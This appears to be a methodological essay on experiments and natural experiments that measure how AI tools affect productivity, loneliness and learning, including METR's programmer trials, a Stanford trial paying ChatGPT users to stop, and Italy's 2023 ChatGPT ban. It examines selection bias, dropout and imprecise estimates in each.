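METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Domenic recorded 31.25 hours of work in the first round, worth about $4,700 at the old rate and $1,600 at the new one. Programmers might have refused because the pay was lower, whatever they thought of AI.

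The task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it shows how the two explanations combine. If the coin toss forbids AI, the programmer has to work 18 more hours. Someone who values an hour of free time at $100 gains $900 from those hours at the old rate and loses $900 at the new one. They would submit the task in the first round and withhold it in the second without changing their mind about AI. Better tools have a similar effect even if pay stays the same, because the more hours AI saves, the more extra hours the programmer has to work when the coin toss forbids it.

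From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. That is plausible, because programmers said they withheld tasks to avoid working without AI. But the tools and the pay changed between the same two rounds, so METR can't tell from the results how much each mattered. It could find out by offering randomly chosen rates of pay and seeing how many people join and which tasks they submit. If money accounts for most of the refusals, a study that pays more could restore the control condition. If expectations are the main reason, the pay needed to recruit programmers for work without AI will keep rising as the tools improve.

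A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) suggests that paying people to go without AI would already be expensive. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, or $2,900 for someone who earns $10,000 a month. METR considers this weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical, an AI model had estimated the salaries, and some people named sums larger than their estimated pay. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that people lose access for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully and would also produce a group without AI. But researchers could afford to pay only the people who minded losing access least, which is a problem for any trial that pays users to abstain.

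### The tasks that nobody submitted

Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time on the 70% of tasks that programmers submit, and 60% on the 30% that they withhold. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, the true saving is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%

The study finds a saving of 10%, which is 15 points too low. The error is the share of tasks withheld (0.3) multiplied by the difference in savings between the withheld tasks and the others (50 points). It would be larger if programmers withheld their longest tasks. If those took twice as long without AI as the others, the true saving would be 33% rather than 25%.

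These numbers are invented. METR reported that 30% to 50% of programmers withheld some tasks, but it did not report what share of all tasks they withheld. It believes refusals affected a minority of programmers and tasks, which would limit the error.

METR also considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI helps these programmers. This assumes that they withheld the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, which depends partly on their ability to judge how much time AI saves. In the first round, programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, but they expected AI to save time when it slowed them down. If AI saved nothing on the withheld tasks in the example, the true saving would be 7%, and the study's 10% would be too high. METR is still probably right that its estimates are too low, since a programmer can hardly mistake 2 hours for 20.

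Even if a study captured every task, researchers would still have to decide which tasks to count. METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks people did before AI from the mix they do now. Time saved on the old tasks understates the value of AI, because people also shift their effort to work that AI has made faster, while time saved on the new tasks overstates it, because people would not have done some of them without AI. For example, if a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the calculated saving is nine hours, even though the researcher would not have built it without AI. Some of the withheld tasks may be like this.

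### The same refusal in a study of mood or skill

Programmers refused to work without AI because they expected to be slower, and speed was what METR was measuring, so METR could at least argue about the direction of its error. People who refuse to give up a chatbot for a study of loneliness may have reasons that would bias the result in either direction.

Suppose 70% of chatbot users agree to a trial that assigns half of them to stop, and chatbots make no difference to these users' loneliness. The trial will correctly find no effect on them, but it won't measure the effect on the 30% who refuse. If they refuse because the chatbot comforts them, and it lowers their loneliness by 5 points, the trial misses an average benefit of 1.5 points across all users. If they refuse because they have become dependent on it, and it has raised their loneliness by 5 points, the trial misses a harm of the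 same size. In either case, they might tell a recruiter that they couldn't manage without it.

A study of skill has the same problem. Some students who refuse to write without AI may have lost the ability to write well unaided, while others may refuse because they use the chatbot as a tutor and are learning from it. Leaving these students out could hide both harm and benefit. A student might also agree to write a weekly exercise unaided but not a dissertation, much as programmers withheld their most laborious tasks from the study. The trial would then measure the effect of AI on the work students cared about least.

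Researchers can learn from refusals if they record them. They could ask everyone they approach about their mood, their chatbot use and their reasons for it before mentioning that some participants will have to stop. They would then know how many people refused and whether the refusers were lonelier than those who agreed, though not how the refusers would have fared without a chatbot.

### Repairing the experiment, or doing without the control

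METR has proposed, among other things, shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay. People who would refuse to give up AI for half of their work might do so for a day. Short experiments suit studies of speed, which can produce a result within hours, but are much less useful for studying slower effects such as dependence or lost skill. Higher pay would not persuade everyone, because some people would refuse any amount researchers could offer.

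Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop programmers from withholding the tasks they dread. But people could still decline to join, and the result would depend on which task the researchers chose. Becker and colleagues let programmers choose their own work partly for this reason. They pointed to an earlier experiment in which AI made people 56% faster at building a very basic web server, a task unlike most software work and probably similar to many examples in the AI's training data.

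METR could also randomise people instead of tasks, so that each programmer used AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would have less reason to withhold individual tasks, but METR expects more of them to refuse to take part, since they could lose AI for all their work in the study. The comparison would also be less precise. With 57 people split into two groups, the 95% confidence interval for a simple difference in averages extends about half a standard deviation either way, however many tasks each person completes.

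To study mood or lasting skill, though, researchers have little choice but to randomise people or whole groups, because AI's effects can carry over from one task or day to the next. METR expects this design to provoke the most refusals.

METR published no new trial of this kind in the following months. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling. METR had also begun to analyse records of programmers' sessions with AI agents. These records show what people did with AI, but researchers still have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

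On 30 November 2026 METR reported a pilot of a redesigned experiment in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making an AI training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

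No one in this comparison had to work without AI, so that couldn't be a reason to refuse to take part. But as with the OpenAI and MIT trial, measuring the effect of using AI versus not using it would still require people willing to go without it.

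## The Stanford experiment of 2026: paying ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, began paying ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for fourteen days and 319 to stop for one day, and compared how lonely the two groups felt. None of the trials described so far had kept people away from all AI assistants for longer than a laboratory session.

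In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Dolan (2026) quotes the study's lead author, Dora Zhao, on why her team chose this design. Earlier work on wellbeing had mostly looked at companionship, a small part of what people do with AI assistants, and many experiments had already had people start using AI. Assistants were common by the time Zhao's team planned its experiment, so the team wanted to study the effects of "sustained usage".

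### The model: leaving Facebook before an election

Economists had already used this design to study social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) found that people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections spent more time offline, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their wellbeing improved, they knew less about the news, and they used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

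Zhao and colleagues borrowed from a larger successor, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). That study recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. It offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the study's many other outcomes.

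The same researchers also estimated the effects without using the random assignment, by comparing heavier with lighter users and by following people over time. These estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This is a strong argument for paying people to stop, even though such trials are expensive and only some users will join them.

The control groups also took a short break from AI, so that they would differ from the treatment groups only in the length of the break and the payment. Everyone was cut off and thought of the study as one about giving something up. If the control groups had carried on as usual, they might have guessed that the researchers expected the others to benefit. Some members might also have lost interest, having signed up to earn money by abstaining. The drawback is a slightly weaker contrast, since the Stanford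 trial measures the effect of thirteen extra days without AI.

### From 7,900 people to 625

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have at least a month's experience with it, and browse mainly with Google Chrome. They also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of those screened, 2,895 would accept the money, 1,250 met every requirement, and 625 entered the trial. It is unclear how many of the other 5,005 turned the offer down, because some may have failed a different requirement first.

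People who valued ChatGPT at more than $40 a week had reason not to join the experiment, much like the programmers who would not work without AI, so the result describes only people willing to give up ChatGPT for that amount. The social media experiments had the same limitation, and fewer than 1% of the people invited completed them.

Participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, such as getting recipes and help with emails. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84.4% of them, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected, not far from the 1.9% of messages on such topics in an earlier analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot every night.

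### What the block could miss

Participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants and every page under them, so they could not switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini in the same browser. The social media experiments had blocked only one platform at a time, and people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other phone apps.

The extension had no control over phones or other browsers. Zhao and colleagues also checked each person's ChatGPT account, which lists recent conversations from every device, but they had no such record for other assistants. If someone used Gemini's phone app or a second ChatGPT account, the researchers would learn of it only if that person admitted it in a survey. Participants in the fourteen-day group earned an $80 bonus for following the rule, so they had a reason to hide any violations.

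The list covered AI assistants, so participants could presumably still see Google's AI summaries and use the AI features in email and office programs. If the fourteen-day group often relied on these instead, the trial understates the effects of giving up AI altogether.

### Less lonely, but in no better mood

The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations (SD). The figures for the break are averages of the surveys taken during the two weeks, and the follow-up figures come from a survey two weeks later.

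| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the break | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support, during the break | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| In-person interactions, during the break | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social life, during the break | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily working time, during the break | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness, at follow-up | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Emotional state, at follow-up | +0.08 | 0.29 |
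| Broader wellbeing, at follow-up | +0.07 | 0.32 |

During the break, too, the groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or broader wellbeing.

The effect on loneliness is small, with a 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, of about −0.19 to −0.01 SD. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Repeated surveys and an adjustment for starting scores made the estimate more precise than a simple group comparison. Even so, a difference below about 0.09 SD would not have been significant, so a true effect of 0.05 SD could have reached significance only if the estimate was too large.

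They also tested loneliness and emotional state as two separate hypotheses, without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. A strict correction would double the p-value for loneliness to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The finding still has some value because the team had named both outcomes in advance.

The evidence on social life is somewhat firmer. Besides the results in the table, the fourteen-day group reported 0.15 SD more social interactions in daily surveys, and the gap widened as the break went on. According to the abstract, people also spent significantly more time socialising. In the detailed results, the average difference of 0.13 SD was not significant (p = 0.077), but the difference grew significantly, by 0.024 SD a day.

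Working time hardly changed, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the extra socialising did not come at the expense of work. But hours are a poor measure of what people lost. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* notes that the trial did not establish whether the quality or quantity of work changed. Someone could work the same hours in both weeks but write four reports with ChatGPT and three without it.

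Zhao and colleagues suggest that stopping chatbot use, even for practical tasks, could make people less lonely because AI replaces small exchanges with other people. When they asked the fourteen-day group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% described little or no change and 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7% mentioned turning to people for help or contact that they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 18.8% described seeking out more contact in general. The explanation fits some participants' answers, but people often misjudge why they feel better.

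In an analysis they call exploratory, Zhao and colleagues also found that people who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end, as were people who were more satisfied with their social lives. But the trial randomised the break from AI, not the socialising, and people who are becoming less lonely for some other reason will probably see more of their friends too.

The estimated drop in loneliness is larger two weeks after the break than during it, but both estimates are so imprecise that the true effect may not have grown. The fourteen-day group also said they were still spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 SD, so the later drop doesn't show that the benefit lasts once people fully go back to AI. However, ChatGPT records that 326 people chose to share showed no significant difference in use. Either the records were too noisy to reveal the change, or people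 overestimated how much they had cut down.

OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant. Zhao and colleagues say that they decided to study ChatGPT before they received the money and that the company had no say in the design or the results, which were not especially favorable to ChatGPT.

### Who stayed to the end

The one-day break was partly meant to keep dropout equal between the groups, but 85.9% of the fourteen-day group (263 people) completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the one-day group (237). This is probably because the groups were paid differently. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but the bonus for abstaining was $80 in the fourteen-day group and $5.71 in the one-day group, a ratio of fourteen to one. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, the ratio was six to one, and completion rates differed by only about two percentage points.

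The fourteen-day group therefore probably includes some people who would have quit if they had been in the other group. They make the break look better than it was if they are busy, sociable people who don't bother with surveys unless $80 depends on it, and worse if they are lonely people who needed the extra incentive.

A method from the economist David Lee puts limits on the damage. It assumes that the larger bonus made some people stay and made nobody leave. The share of extra people among those who finished in the fourteen-day group is then

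(85.9% − 74.3%) ÷ 85.9% = 13.5%

or about 36 of the 263. Nobody knows which 36. The method removes the 13.5% with the lowest loneliness scores, then starts again and removes the 13.5% with the highest, to see how far the average can move in each direction.

The following calculation is a rough one and does not come from the Stanford paper. It assumes that loneliness scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Cutting a share p from one end of such a curve moves the average of the rest by

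φ(z) ÷ (1 − p)

standard deviations, where z is the point of the cut and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. For p = 0.135, z is about 1.10 and φ(z) is 0.217, so the average moves by 0.217 ÷ 0.865, or 0.25 SD. An effect of −0.10 SD could then be anything from −0.35 to +0.15. In the worst case, giving up AI made people lonelier.

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start narrows this range, because it removes the variation in final scores that starting scores predict. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, the remaining variation has a spread of 0.6 SD, and the average can move by 0.15 SD either way. The range becomes −0.25 to +0.05, which still includes zero. It would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which is unusually high for a questionnaire that people answer weeks apart.

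The same calculation for the Facebook experiment gives a shift of about 0.05 SD before any adjustment. Allcott and colleagues reported that quitting Facebook improved emotional state even in the worst case. The effect of quitting Instagram was smaller, and no improvement remained in the worst case.

The worst case is unlikely, though. To cancel the whole effect, the 36 extra people would have to be about 0.74 SD less lonely, on average, than others in their group who had started out equally lonely. I can't easily think of a reason why they would differ that much. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant, because the result was so close to the threshold.

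Zhao and colleagues address dropout in two ways. Their main model uses every survey, so someone who dropped out after a week still contributes that week's answers. They also repeated the analysis with only the first and final surveys, as they had originally planned, and gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left. If young men dropped out most often, for example, the young men who stayed would count for more. The estimates were similar in size and direction to those from the main model.

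Neither reply helps if people left for reasons the surveys did not record, such as a new relationship or a bad week at work. The worst-case range is so much wider because it allows for such reasons. I think dropout probably does not explain the entire effect, but the trial can't show whether the effect is 0.10 SD, half that or close to nothing.

Paying the one-day group $80 as well would have reduced the problem and cost at most about $24,000 more. It would also have removed another difference between the groups, since one could expect $74 more than the other. The money probably doesn't explain the result, though, because a windfall should improve people's mood at least as much as their social lives, and mood did not change.

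### Slips, and knowing what the study is about

The 81% compliance rate in the fourteen-day group includes only people who finished the trial. Of the 306 people assigned to that group, 214 (70%) are known to have completed two weeks without AI.

If the people who broke the rule got no benefit, the effect on those who kept it would be −0.10 ÷ 0.81, or about −0.12 SD. But a single message counted as a violation, and someone whose only message came on the twelfth day probably still got most of any benefit. Unless many others used AI undetected, the effect on the people who complied is therefore likely to lie between −0.10 and −0.12 SD, so compliance matters much less here than dropout.

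Participants also knew which group they were in, which is harder to deal with. The one-day break gave everyone the same first impression of the study, but from the second day only one group could use ChatGPT again. People who have spent a week without AI, answering daily questions about how many people they have talked to, can guess what the researchers are studying. They may then report more conversations, or start more, because the question keeps coming up. The one-day group answered the same questions but had less reason to think their answers should change.

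The results count somewhat against this. A participant who wanted to please the researchers would probably report being happier as well as less lonely, and the fourteen-day group did not. But all the social outcomes are self-reported. In a future trial, researchers could check some of them by counting phone calls and messages to friends, with participants' permission.

### Stopping after long use

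Suppose that dropout and expectations explain none of the result, and that two weeks without AI really does lower loneliness by 0.10 SD. It would still not follow that taking up AI had raised these people's loneliness by 0.10 SD. In the notation used for the classroom experiments, with Y(h, s) now a loneliness score, h marks a history of using AI and s marks its use during the two weeks. The effect of having become a user is

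Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

The trial estimates the first bracket at about 0.10 SD. The second bracket is the effect that remains after two weeks without AI. If people have let friendships lapse over two years of asking ChatGPT instead of their friends, two weeks won't bring all of those friendships back, and the second bracket might be 0.30 SD. The total harm would then be 0.40 SD, four times what the trial found. If ChatGPT instead helped people find jobs where they made friends, the second bracket might be −0.20 SD. Becoming a user would then have made them less lonely overall, even though a break from AI also made them less lonely.

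The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the number of minutes they spent on it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time, so removing it changes more. That may be right, but the trial did not randomly assign how long people had held their accounts. Early adopters differ from later ones in their jobs and habits, and may have had more colleagues to turn to during the break.

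A temporary break also differs from a life without AI. People who know that ChatGPT will be back in two weeks can put off tasks they dread, and their friends may not mind extra questions for that long, but neither would work for a year. Everyone around the participants also still had AI, so a colleague who got a question from one of them could pass it on to ChatGPT. If nobody in a society used chatbots, people might be more sociable than they were in the trial, or they might get tired of answering each other's questions.

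Stopping could hurt people who are attached to a chatbot, a harm they would not face if they had never started using one. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users of AI companions grieve even when an update changes the companion's personality. A trial that took such a companion away for two weeks might find that users became lonelier, but this would not show that the companion had made them less lonely than they would have been if they had never used it.

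A different kind of trial tests what happens when people start using a chatbot. In one described by Fortune (2026), people spent a month typing personal stories to a chatbot. They enjoyed it, but compared with a control group they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that such conversations may sometimes prolong rumination and make people less inclined to go out.

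Loneliness rose when people started using a chatbot in this trial, which is consistent with the Stanford experiment, where it fell when people stopped. But the trials measured the effects of different kinds of use. This one assigned people to personal conversations with a chatbot, while the Stanford experiment took away a tool that people used mostly for work. Rumination is unlikely to explain why someone feels less lonely after they stop using ChatGPT for tasks like spreadsheets. Both kinds of use may reduce contact with other people, for different reasons.

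### Ten workers and their diaries

A much smaller study shows in more detail what people do without a chatbot. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked heavy users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Most were students, and the others included a software developer, an English tutor and a DJ. They could quit at any time if the stress became too much, and each received about $48.

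The diaries seem compatible with the Stanford finding, even though participants felt that they burdened other people by asking for help. One avoided asking for fear of being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. But not having a chatbot led some participants to ask anyway, and two found the help better than a chatbot's. Another thought that people would discuss things more actively with each other if the break lasted a year. These accounts fit the idea that AI replaces small exchanges between people, and the fear of being a burden may explain why people don't return to them on their own.

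The diaries also record downsides that a survey of working hours would miss. People lowered their standards for writing, gave up on some searches and postponed tasks until the study was over. One person said they would not have taken part with a coding assignment that week, because they had never done one without ChatGPT. Several felt prouder of work they had done alone. In the Stanford trial, two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD on both measures. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Having managed without AI might be satisfying in itself.

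Oh and colleagues had no control group and chose people who scored high on dependence, so their study can show what such a break is like but not how large its effects are. The number of diary entries is also uninformative, because the total of 200 is exactly the required minimum of five a day for ten people over four days. The researchers excluded an eleventh participant, who did not follow the rules, from the analysis. That is understandable in a study of going without chatbots, but someone who can't manage four days may be the most informative case.

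Unlike the Stanford team, Oh and colleagues addressed AI in search. They relied on people to abstain voluntarily and offered two browser extensions to those who found it difficult, one that blocks websites and one called "Bye Bye, Google AI".

### Taking access away and giving it back

Researchers can also use each person as their own control. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study that lasts about two weeks and has four phases. Participants first use AI as normal. A tool then blocks AI but lets them bypass the block. In the third phase the tool blocks AI completely, and in the fourth they get normal access back. Participants answer short questions three times a day and visit a laboratory five times to do thinking tasks, while sensors record brain activity, heart activity, breathing and pupil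 size. Recruitment has closed, and the university has not posted results.

The last phase is the most useful feature of this design. Suppose practice adds two points to a person's score at each visit, so the four phases would produce scores of 50, 52, 54 and 56 if the block had no effect. Comparing only the first and third phases would then suggest that losing AI makes people think better. If the scores are 50, 52, 51 and 56, practice can't explain why they fell during the full block and then recovered. Fatigue or a deadline that week could still explain the drop, unless participants start at different times.

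If the tool records how often people bypass it during the weak-block phase, the researchers will have a measure of reliance that does not depend on self-reports. They could then see whether the people who bypass the block most also show the largest changes in thinking or mood once they can no longer do so.

Like the Stanford trial, the Calgary study can't detect a change that doesn't reverse, because such a change would be present in all four phases. *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, another planned trial, from Renmin University of China, would randomly assign people to have AI or restricted access to it and measure their performance on cognitive tasks. The AEA RCT Registry lists it as "in development". If its participants are also existing users, it will have the same limitation.

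## Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023 as a natural experiment

Trials that ask people to give up chatbots miss everyone who refuses. In the spring of 2023, all of Italy lost access to ChatGPT at once, including users who would have refused to join such a trial. That makes the ban a natural experiment, a change in access that researchers did not arrange. Three papers have used it to study programmers.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT

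On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed people the titles of other users' conversations and may also have exposed names, email addresses and some credit card details. Press reports of the bug prompted Italy's data-protection authority, Garante Privacy, to open an inquiry, according to its decision *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). On 30 March the authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

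*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the authority's reasons: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, it did not check that users were at least 13, and ChatGPT got facts about people wrong. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy on 31 March. It restored access on 28 April after agreeing to give users more information and rights (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023).

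A privacy regulator chose the date of the ban for reasons unrelated to how Italians were working or feeling that week. ChatGPT was only four months old then, so its users had less of a habit to break than the people the Stanford team paid to stop in 2026.

All three papers use difference-in-differences, so they also rely on the assumption of parallel trends, which is less safe because the ban began nine days before Easter.

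### Three papers and three answers

All three papers use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub keeps a public, time-stamped record of what each person does, which is why economists studied programmers rather than groups such as lonely people or schoolchildren.

Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the ban was still in force. They later replaced it with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). The third paper is *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025).

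| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban studied | First two working days, then the next three | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Publishing a release that day | Any productive activity that day | Number of contributions that week |
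| Overall result | Releases down by about 50% for two days, among people with a listed organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Newer accounts | Smaller fall, not significant | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |

The 50% fall in the 2023 paper refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, about 2.4% published a release on a given day. In Italy this share fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to Austria and France. The sample included roughly 960 such Italians, so about 12 fewer people a day published a release. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 10% to about 90%. Total activity and two broader measures of output did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly among programmers without a listed organisation.

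A fall of half is also hard to believe. If half of these programmers used ChatGPT, every one of those users would have had to stop publishing releases to cause a fall that large.

For the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Monday to Thursday in the week before the ban with the same days in the week after. They found no significant change in the share of Italians who did productive work on GitHub. But people with accounts from 2017 or later, whom they class as less experienced, became more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 517 programming questions and got 52% wrong.

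Easter could also explain the rise. Most Spaniards have the Thursday before Easter off and most Spanish schools close all week, so Italians may look busier by comparison in that week of any year. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the week before Easter 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. Less experienced Italians again appeared more active, by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points during the ban. The 2022 figure is not statistically significant, and they find it reassuring. But the sample was smaller and the estimate is nearly as large as the one they attribute to the ban, so the result doesn't rule out an Easter effect. Spanish holidays can't be the whole explanation, though, since they report similar results after leaving out each comparison country in turn.

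The overall result depends on the statistical model too. The main model lets Italy and the comparison countries follow separate trends, which are hard to estimate from eight days of data. In a model without those trends, Italians became 5% more likely to be active during the ban, a statistically significant change.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite, a fall in output that was largest among people with the newest accounts. They argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at too short a period. But they estimate that output had already fallen by about 8% in the first week of the ban, so the length of the study can't explain the disagreement.

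The different measures probably explain more of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted how many people were active, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did, possibly only in weeks when a person did something. Their 88,022 people over 16 weeks should produce 1.4 million weekly records, but their summary statistics cover about 580,000.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 programmers are active in a normal week and make 6 contributions each, and that during the ban 53 are active and make 5.6 each. The number of active programmers rises by 6% and contributions per active programmer fall by 7%, but the total barely changes, from 300 to 297. Both papers could then be right about what they measured, while programmers' total output would be about the same with or without ChatGPT. Consistent with this, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change when they measured the amount of output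 and included inactive days.

### How the ban leaked

OpenAI blocked people by location, so Italians could get back in with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with the rest of the European Union. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose 52 points on an index from 0 to 100, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, has unlisted entry points called bridges that are harder to block. The number of Italians using bridges rose about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

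These figures show that people looked for ways round the ban, but the 52 points measure a change in search interest, not the share of ChatGPT users who succeeded. People who get round a ban make its measured effect smaller, as participants who break the rules do in a trial. If 30% of users got round this one, a true effect of −10 would appear as −7. Researchers could correct for that by dividing by 0.7, but nobody knows the actual percentage for Italy.

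Even if researchers knew exactly what percentage of users got round the ban, they would underestimate its average effect if those users needed ChatGPT most. Suppose losing access would lower scores by 24 points for the 30% who got round the ban and by 4 points for the other 70%. The average effect is still −10, but the 30% never lose access, so researchers measure only 0.7 × −4 = −2.8. Dividing by 0.7 gives −4, less than half the true average.

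Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their 2024 results as a lower bound because some people got round the ban. That holds only if the ban would have affected those people in the same direction as everyone else. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the brief fall in releases to the hours programmers spent trying to regain access. The ban itself caused that lost time, so the fall is little evidence of how programmers work without AI.

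The average also includes people who had never used ChatGPT, so it understates the effect on those who lost access. If 30% of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and 30% of those got round the ban, only 21% of programmers lost access. Their output would have had to fall by about 30% to produce the 6.4% drop in average output that Bonabi and colleagues found.

During the ban, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as people type. Bonabi and colleagues found that the ban had similar effects in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it didn't, so it seems few people switched to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could also use two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. But Bonabi and colleagues write that Bard launched in Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, both after the ban, so Italians would have needed a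 VPN to use either.

### Did anyone learn less, or more?

Bonabi and colleagues also measured knowledge sharing, which they define as reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions. In their abstract, they attribute a 9.6% increase to ChatGPT access, but knowledge sharing did not change significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT. The 9.6% comes from comparing the four weeks after the ban ended with the eight weeks before it began, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that getting it back freed up time for helping others, but that doesn't explain why people helped less before the ban, when they had the same tool. The increase is significant on its own in only one of the four weeks after the ban.

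The study's closest measure to cognition is skill, measured by the number of programming languages each person used for the first time. This number fell by 8.4% during the ban, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of 1%, so it includes no change. Using a language for the first time is also different from learning it, since ChatGPT can write code that its user can't read.

Outages allow a more direct test of learning. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, studied 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university in the spring of 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT for homework, so they had ChatGPT answer each question 50 times and measured how closely each student's code matched the most similar answer. They then used OpenAI's records of when ChatGPT was down. Students working during an outage had less chance to copy, for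 a reason unrelated to their ability or effort. If these students did better on later questions, copying had probably been hindering their learning.

Lehmann and colleagues found that submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's, rather than completely different from it, lowered the grade on every later question by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Copying had no significant effect on the grade for the copied answer itself.

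The size of the effect is doubtful. Outages were only weakly related to how much a student had copied in the past. The F-statistic was 5.6, and a common rule of thumb is that estimates of this kind can be badly off when it is below 10. The estimate implies that a student who copied ten answers outright, instead of submitting ten of average similarity, would lose about 0.35 on every later question. A loss that large seems unlikely given the average grade of 0.95. A simpler analysis that ignored the outages found a loss one third as large.

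Students also had three days for each assignment, so many could have waited for ChatGPT to come back. In two laboratory experiments in the same paper, with 107 and 69 participants, access to a chatbot made no significant difference to learning overall.

### No measurements of mood

No known study has used the ban or an outage to measure loneliness, mood or any other aspect of wellbeing. Researchers can download GitHub records years later, but to measure how lonely Italians felt in April 2023, they would have needed a survey that was already running in Italy and elsewhere and asked the same questions every week or two.

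It would also have had to be enormous. Suppose that 10% of Italian adults used ChatGPT and that losing it changed their loneliness by 0.1 SD, about the effect in the Stanford trial. The national average would move by 0.01 SD. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d²

people, which comes to roughly 157,000 Italians and as many people elsewhere. If 30% of users got round the ban, the number rises to 320,000. A survey that recorded who used ChatGPT beforehand could be far smaller, because researchers could look at users alone.

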